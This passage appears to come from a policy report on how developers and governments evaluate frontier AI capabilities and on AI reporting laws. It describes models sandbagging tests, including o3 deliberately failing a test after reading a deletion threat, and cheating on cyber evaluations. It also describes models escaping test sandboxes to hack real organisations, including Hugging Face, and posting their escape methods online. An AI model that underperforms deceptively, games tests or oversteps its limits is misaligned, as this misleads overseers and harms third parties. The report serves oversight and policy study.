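In the password experiments, researchers knew that each model was performing below its ability. A real tester would have to work out whether a poor score reflects sandbagging or a weak model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by UK AISI, set up a contest to see whether testers could do this. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, one on many kinds of task and the other only on hacking exercises. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers.

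A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal signals. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and cleared Cedar, the broad sandbagger, writing that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar had learned to answer like a real, smaller model, so its mistakes looked natural. Another model was a copy of a small public model, padded to look larger, and the blue team found its ordinary failures suspicious because they expected a model that size to do better.

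The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct example raised Cedar's scores so much that they identified it, but they still judged only two of the five models correctly. Training the narrow sandbagger on other subjects revealed nothing, and they ran out of time to train it on a hacking example. A later check showed that this would have raised its hacking score by about 35 percentage points, probably enough for the team to identify it.

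Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Training on one correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But the same training sometimes improved models that had not been sandbagging, by ten points in one case, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Officials can still use the result to decide what safeguards a model needs, because that decision depends on the model's ability and not on the reason for its earlier score. An authority that wants to penalise a developer for concealment needs to know the reason, which an elicitation test alone will not establish.

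The contest had only one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, so it gives no reliable detection rate. Training these models directly to underperform may also have made them harder to catch than a model that decides to underperform by reasoning about it, because that reasoning may leave a written trace. Taylor and colleagues also warn that real sandbaggers might resist retraining better than their models did.

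There is less evidence that models sandbag unless someone makes them. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on harmless ones. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, points out that in this kind of experiment the researchers had told the model to answer wrongly. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can sandbag, but weak evidence that it would do so uninstructed. UK AISI found that some models released up to October 2025 could underperform strategically when prompted, but that none had yet been seen to try it spontaneously.

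One experiment comes closer to spontaneous sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test. The test material included a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. The researchers had invented the threat, but the result shows that a model's score can depend on what it has read about the consequences of scoring well.

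### Evaluation awareness

A model must be able to recognise tests to behave differently in them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families studied.

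Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on awareness, because they asked the models directly, and a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. That holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The real conversations in the study came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic. Some of the apparent awareness also came from writing style. About 11% of the variation in ratings came from differences in which model had written the transcript, which should not have mattered.

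Researchers have also looked for signs that models recognise tests without asking the models directly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models extremely rarely write that they may be in a test, but treats this rate as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Internal signals suggest more recognition than written remarks do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements in which signals associated with recognising a test appeared in about 26% of problems from one programming benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of conversations with real users who had agreed to share them.

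The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which adjusting a model's internal signs of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another experiment from the same year, which found that stating that they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model appeared to have recognised the evaluation.

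Most of this work concerns a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. A model's recognising that it is being tested is a more serious problem for propensity tests than for capability tests. A model that recognises a hacking exercise still has to hack into something to pass, so recognition would spoil the result only if it led the model to hold back or cheat. Further training can often restore a skill that a model is withholding, but no comparable method shows how a model would behave if it believed nobody was testing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves open how reliably future systems will be able to recognise well-designed evaluations.

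### Tests that become too easy, and models that cheat

A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it. It then cannot distinguish a good model from a much better one, and the lower bound it provides on capability stops rising while capability continues to grow. IAPS observes that frontier models increasingly saturate capability benchmarks. In UK AISI's tests, models overtook biologists with doctorates on open-ended biology questions in 2024 and have since moved well ahead.

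Saturation matters most for tests that developers use to rule out a danger. A model that does worse than a biology student on questions about viruses probably cannot guide anyone through making one. A model that does better than a professor might be able to, but a high score does not establish this, because answering questions is only part of the work. Once every new model scores high, the test can no longer rule out the danger, and testers need slower and more expensive methods, such as studies of how much a model helps non-experts plan laboratory work. Those may not be ready before the next release.

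Cheating can also make tests overstate what a model can do. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds a stored answer or a loophole in the scoring program, its success does not show that it has the skill the test was meant to measure. Testers have to read what the model did before they can treat even a success as a lower bound on its ability, and a score sent to a regulator without that check may be too high or too low.

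### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Governments need to know what the next model will be able to do, not only what the current one can do, and researchers disagree about how well anyone can predict this. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, for example, accuracy on simple arithmetic stayed near zero as the models grew, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities emerge in the same way, tests on today's models may give no warning of them.

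Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of this suddenness came from how researchers scored answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each part right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it gives a fully correct answer 0.1% of the time. That rises to 3% at 70% per part, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. Steady improvement on the parts therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

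This argument is more useful for forecasting than for reassuring officials. A cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if any one of them fails, so the danger can still arrive quickly even when the underlying skill grows slowly. Tests should therefore measure success on each step, because a rise from 50% to 70% per step is a warning that would barely show up in a count of completed attacks.

Later work has had some success predicting what models can do. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. But on another task, where larger models had been doing worse, GPT-4 unexpectedly did better. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that training small models on a task made the jump in performance appear at a smaller size. In some cases this let them predict whether an ability would emerge in models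 trained with up to four times as much computing power. That could give a developer at most one generation's notice, and only for a task it had thought to test.

Forecasts of hacking ability have been less stable. UK AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling period to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, and two later models then beat the new trend by a wide margin. Over a year, the time grows almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. A government that had scheduled its cyber defences by the first estimate would have fallen well behind.

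### What the experiments imply for companies and governments

A government that wants the best estimate of a model's abilities for the least money has good reason to make the developer produce it. The developer can train the model on worked examples, use a version without refusals and pay for long runs. A law could require the developer to use these methods and describe them. The Singapore Consensus recommends that an evaluation report give the version of the system, the test environment, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk. A statement that a model "showed no dangerous capability" could be based on ten attempts or ten thousand, so officials would also need the number of attempts to work out how high the model's success rate could still be.

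A developer with better access still needs to know which skills to test for. In the auditing game, training the narrow sandbagger on other subjects did not reveal its hacking ability, and an honest model may also have a skill that appears only when someone tests for it directly. Government specialists in fields such as nuclear weapons may be able to write the missing tasks and the worked examples needed for further training.

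How much a second tester adds depends on how different its tests are. Suppose a company's tests find a dangerous capability 70% of the time and a government's find it 50% of the time. If the two sets of tests fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss the capability in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of cases, half as often as the company's tests alone. If the government only repeats some of the company's tests, both will still miss it in 30% of cases. Government testing that copies the company's methods can catch a false report, but it will do little to reveal a capability the company honestly missed.

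Government testers also need permission to train the models. If they could only prompt them, their conditions would be close to those in the first phase of the auditing game, where skilled people who each had about a working week cleared the wrong model.

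## Cases in which developers learned late what their models could do

The developer of a new frontier model doesn't know what a test ought to find, unlike researchers who hide a skill in a model themselves. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed things they had learned late about their own models. These cases involve three kinds of ignorance. A developer may not know that a capability exists, may misjudge the level of a known capability, or may know what the model can do but not expect the model to do it unasked. More and harder tests help with the first two kinds, but less with unexpected use, which depends on how a model behaves during long tasks in realistic surroundings.

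### Mythos Preview's hacking ability

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to mount an attack. One of the flaws, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

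Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and note that the same improvements help a model both repair flaws and exploit them.

Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In Anthropic's 250-trial test of the same task, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

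Other tests gave much less sign of a jump. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws from short descriptions, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview 0.83, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Those scores alone would have suggested steady progress. Success at building complete exploits can still jump, because every step has to work. The Firefox figure also overstates the breadth of the skill, because the test left out some of the browser's defences and almost every successful run used the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models after Anthropic removed those two flaws.

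Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour safety review, the company's first of that kind, before giving staff wide access to the model on February 24. Anthropic recorded that it expected strong general abilities, but not a large jump in hacking ability. Even the general gains came faster than before, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 on Anthropic's own index of overall capability, depending on where the comparison starts. The company also admitted that, late in its evaluations, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

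Anthropic's staff therefore had the model for six weeks before the public heard of it. The March statement was accurate about Opus 4.6 but a poor guide to what the company's unreleased model could do. Some outsiders knew more because Anthropic gave early versions to external testers, including government organisations. In their tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial system, although its results were still improving when it reached the token limit. Anthropic then gave the model only to selected partners for defensive work. A reporting duty that begins at general release would not have covered the model, but Anthropic published a system card anyway.

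### The attack on HAWK

In April, Anthropic described flaws that its model had found, all of which were programmers' mistakes. By June, the company knew that the model could also find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message is authentic, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

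Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and Mythos Preview found a much better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody was yet using HAWK in real products.

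Earlier human researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently. They had not settled whether anyone could when Mythos Preview found such a symmetry.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June and published it on July 28. In April, it had described the model's hacking ability at length, using practice challenges, known software flaws, Firefox exploits and simulated networks. None of those tests involved finding a new attack on the mathematics of a cipher. The model could presumably have found one in April, but nobody knew because nobody had set it the problem. An official who asked Anthropic about this capability that month could have received an honest answer and learned nothing. NIST had an obvious reason to ask, and with access to the model it could have paid for the same search itself.

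A second result in the same post shows how easily a tester could have stopped too soon. Another Anthropic researcher asked the model to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The first runs produced only the answer that the task was impossible. The researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need prompting. After that message and a few more like it, the model found an attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack does not affect the full cipher. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside commentary, calls the HAWK and AES results very different in quality, so they don't measure the same level of skill.

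The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Anthropic wrote that it was reaching the limits of its knowledge of cryptography. A government with expert cryptographers could help check such results even if the company ran every test.

### Models under test that reached outside systems

Developers switch off many safeguards during hacking tests and rely on a sealed test environment to prevent harm. Several times between January and July 2026, models in such tests reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems.

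Anthropic had already seen milder trouble with Mythos Preview. When it first gave the model to staff, it did not know how much risk early versions posed by taking reckless shortcuts. It later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one, a tester asked the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message. The model did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic had cleared the model for internal use after the 24-hour review, and its automated audits could not reproduce the long working sessions in which the trouble arose. Anthropic published all this in April, so outsiders could have known that a capable model might overstep its instructions during a hacking task.

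The largest case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's models, chiefly one built for internal research, broke into the platform while trying to pass a hacking test. The main intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19, an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's systems set off an investigation, and on July 20 the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's announcement. According to OpenAI's timeline,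 they made the connection four days after that announcement.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to recognise that its own models were responsible, but some staff had seen warning signs eight weeks earlier. In late May, one team noticed an agent (a model working through a task on its own) using an unauthorised message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and fixed the problems they had found, and testing resumed on July 7. The managers in charge of the response did not know what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner.

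One team at OpenAI had evidence that the people making decisions lacked or did not understand. In the economic models, a company is either informed or ignorant, which leaves out this possibility. A law that requires a company to report what it knows would have to define whose knowledge counts. OpenAI also had evidence that it had not read. When it later searched millions of old records, it found that related forms of cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

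Outsiders knew very little at first. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI later asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period excluded the warnings in May and June.

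**Anthropic.** OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the review on July 23, covered 141,006 old test runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. In each, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test built by Irregular, a security testing company. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

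That search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, about seven months later, while collecting records for METR to examine. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later assessment said Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written. Anthropic published the July account within a week of finding the incidents, and officials who relied on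 it would have had an incomplete diagnosis for a month.

Meta's case became public through the press. Mann, citing unnamed sources, reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company during a test with Irregular, an outside tester. Meta confirmed it to Fortune (2026) on August 6, though a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the disclosure to August 5. Meta blamed an error by Irregular and said it was still investigating, according to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. It is unclear when the test took place, how Meta noticed the break-in and whether it had to search old records.

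OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more cases on August 4, both of which it had learned about from outside testers. In one, a model broke into a real website during a test by Irregular. The other occurred in a test by UK AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access to make the test realistic. UK AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. UK AISI thinks one possible cause is that staff had not told the models exactly how they could use the internet. Like the companies, the government testers did not foresee the behaviour, but they noticed it quickly because they were monitoring the test as it ran.

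| Models and setting | When it happened (2026) | When the developer knew | How the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own test (Hugging Face) | July 11–13 | July 20 | Security alert, then comparison with Hugging Face's findings |
| OpenAI, test by Irregular | Unclear | July 29 | Irregular told it |
| OpenAI, test by UK AISI | Test began July 25 | August 3 | UK AISI told it |
| Anthropic, three cases in Irregular's tests | Earliest in April | July 23–24 | Search of old records |
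| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | Gathering records for METR |
| Meta, test by Irregular | Unclear | By August 6 | Unclear |

The companies knew that these models could hack, because they were testing that ability. In Anthropic's first three cases, the models used only basic techniques. The company did not expect them to attack real organisations, and it did not know that its partner's test environment was open to the internet. OpenAI also misjudged how skilled its models were. It had designed its barriers around its understanding of the threat at the time, and its models got past them by finding unknown flaws.

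A better test might have revealed the behaviour in advance. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal it, and the company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and had no permitted solution. In an exercise of this kind that Anthropic built later, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying of the company's incidents, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. It is uncertain whether a government tester would have thought of that exercise sooner.

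### How much the developers knew

The same cases also support relying on developers. Anthropic's staff discovered Mythos Preview's hacking ability, the cryptographic attacks and all four of its incidents. OpenAI's own alert started the investigation that identified its models. Some victims noticed nothing, so a government waiting for complaints would have missed those cases. Only Anthropic could search 481 million of its transcripts, and outsiders could not have tested Mythos Preview without the company's permission.

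Developers expected capabilities to rise quickly. Anthropic's review before internal use is evidence of that, and OpenAI now predicts that other companies' models, including open-weight ones, will soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack. But developers did not accurately predict which skill would jump or when. Governments have not clearly done better. UK AISI's estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing proved too low within months.

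But developers can know more about their models than anyone else and still learn things too late. Even under the strictest reporting duty, officials could not have learned about Anthropic's January incident before August unless the duty also required the company to read its records. A reporting duty would have had more effect at OpenAI, where staff had already seen unauthorised internet access in May.

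### Cases that nobody has disclosed

Disclosed cases cannot show how often developers learn late, because some incidents are still undiscovered and companies may not have disclosed others. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in a separate report and wants companies to log them systematically. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular also lists Google as a customer. This is not evidence of an incident at Google, but the three companies with known cases may not be the only ones that used the faulty set-up.

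A collection of surprises is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out the occasions when a developer measured a new model correctly before release, which don't make news. Incident counts can't be used to rank companies either, since a company that never read its old records would have none to report. Anthropic's first search found six runs with a break-in among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and its total rose when it searched again.

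## What the reporting laws require and what they leave unseen

Most of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 comes from the companies' own accounts. California and the EU already require some of this reporting by law, and New York and Illinois soon will. The wording of these laws determines what information reaches a government, how soon, and what officials can do if they doubt it.

### The federal duty of 2023

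President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government call on industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report to the federal government on the training, its protection of the model's parameters against theft, and the results of its safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help people make biological weapons or exploit software flaws. The order left most of the testing to the companies. It also told the Energy Department to develop its own tools for evaluating models, so the administration did not treat company reports as enough.

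President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the duty after less than 15 months. He could do so without a vote because Congress had never put the duty into law.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every developer of a model above that threshold to publish basic facts about it at release and to report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

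The companies decide most of what goes into these documents. A large developer has to describe how it sets danger thresholds and uses outside testers, and then follow that description. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, so a cautious company lawyer might advise promising little. The law also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that is reasonably and honestly wrong about its model avoids that penalty, so it has little more reason to investigate further than the ignorant companies in the economic models do.

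The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand test records or test a model. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and makes enforcement depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents. Engineers elsewhere in the company who noticed something strange would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

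New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions but creates a better-equipped regulator than California's, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that the large developers pay for. The office can add reporting requirements by rule, and large developers must file a statement with it every two years identifying themselves and their main owners.

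New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The more important difference may be when the clock starts. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident, but in New York it can start once the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. New York's wording is better suited to a situation like OpenAI's in July, when staff held pieces of evidence that nobody had put together. Both states require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

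Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. It was the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or charging a fee that depends on their findings. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid them to make copies or take notes.

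The Illinois audit checks whether the company complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, but it need not include any test of a model. State officials are entitled to the auditor's report only after the company has removed trade secrets and other sensitive material. Even if an auditor correctly found that a developer ran every test it promised, officials would still not know whether the tests were hard enough.

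### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate others. According to Commission guidance, developers must notify the Commission of these models, evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, details these duties for companies that sign it.

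Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require documents and any further information it needs to judge compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). Its AI Office can also evaluate a model if the documents were insufficient to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). The Commission can appoint outside experts and seek access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*).

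| Rules | Who is covered | Deadline for incidents | What officials may demand or test | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | None | Reports on training, security and test results | Penalties under the Defense Production Act |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶; most duties only above $500 million revenue | 15 days | Summaries and incident reports; no power to test | $1 million per violation |
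| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, for models with a link to New York | 72 hours | As in California, plus new reporting duties by rule | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| Illinois (from 2027; audits from 2028) | As in California | 72 hours | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Separate limit for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Documents, answers and the Commission's own evaluations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

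Of these regimes, only the EU's gives officials a legal right to test a model even if its developer objects. Its fines can also be much larger. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Which events a company must report

The three state laws define a critical safety incident almost identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, death or injury after loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in an evaluation designed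 to elicit it does not count.

Under this wording, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. OpenAI's models got past their barriers during a test, but the test was designed to measure hacking. Lawyers could argue about whether the models had deceived their developer and how much the risk of catastrophe had risen. OpenAI announced its role the day after establishing it, so a deadline would have made little difference. A deadline also cannot start until the company notices the incident, as Anthropic's January case showed.

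The definition of catastrophic risk also does not clearly cover a model that helps a criminal who stays in charge of a cyberattack. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight", expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and evasion of human control. Claude Mythos Preview could write exploits overnight for engineers with no security training, and a risk assessment that kept to the statute could leave out that use. The weakness in HAWK, which the model found with a researcher guiding it, would be even harder to fit under the definition. Anthropic published both findings, but a less open company could have complied with SB 53 without mentioning either.

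### Models that stay inside the company

All three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is due only when someone outside the company can use it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) studied what the laws of California, New York and the EU require before then. Models inside a company often have fewer safeguards and more access than the versions customers get. Staff may use versions that never refuse a request, and may connect them to the company's code or let them start training runs.

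California and New York require frameworks to cover internal use, and a large developer must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively." The quarterly reports contain summaries but not the test data behind them, and the company decides which changes to a model are large enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to report.

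Mythos Preview shows how much the timing of the quarterly summaries matters. Anthropic's staff began using the model widely on February 24, and the public heard of it on April 7. California could have learned about it from a summary due at the end of March, a week before the announcement. If the summaries had been due in mid-February and mid-May, the state would have first learned about it from the news.

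On paper, European rules cover more of what a company does internally. Kwon and Casper argue that using a model internally in the EU can count as putting it into service, although nobody has tested this in court. The code requires evaluations throughout a model's life, and reports of serious cybersecurity breaches even if the model is never released. But a developer doesn't have to give the AI Office its detailed report on a model until it places the model on the market. Before that, officials mainly see a high-level description of the company's procedures.

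Kwon and Casper's broader criticism is that regulators may struggle to establish jurisdiction over internal systems. A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company before demanding information and checking compliance. But whether an AI law applies to an internal system may depend on its training compute, abilities or use, and the regulator often cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. Internal systems are also hard to detect from outside. Kwon and Casper's strongest example is a 2025 federal bill that would let officials demand a developer's code, data and parameters, but only if they already knew whom to ask. New York's register lists the companies but not the models they are running.

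The problem is smaller in practice because so few developers work at the frontier that officials can identify them, OpenAI included, without a register. Officials are more likely not to know which model or ability to ask about. A general order requiring developers to list every model they use internally, with its latest test results, would avoid much of that difficulty. The Commission can arguably issue such an order if it needs the answers to judge compliance, and New York's office could write a rule requiring the same. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power.

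### Thresholds that miss later gains

All these laws use training compute to determine which models they cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research had found models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to be especially dangerous. Supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that used the same threshold, mostly defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

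In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller model called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Reasoning models also improve when they get more computing power to work on a question. In UK AISI's simulated attacks, giving models ten times as much computing power to work with during the task raised their performance by up to 59%, with no change in their training compute.

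The state laws meet part of this objection by counting further training towards the total. Suppose a company uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations in pre-training. If post-training makes up 1% of the total, as was once typical, the total is about 0.91 × 10²⁶ and the law does not apply. If it makes up 15%, within the range Ball and Ramakrishnan reported for 2025, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. Someone still has to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing power used to generate artificial training data, and a company close to the threshold has a reason to leave them out. Computing power used to run the finished model does not count, and neither do better tools or a group of small models working together.

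The states' revenue test creates another gap. A start-up with few customers but billions from investors could train a model using far more than 10²⁶ operations without having to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. The state would require only basic facts about the model, truthful statements about risk and reports of critical incidents.

A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject this for now, because researchers disagree about how to measure such abilities and because developers would have a reason not to investigate them. The same incentive against testing appears in the economic models.

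### Regulation as a way of learning

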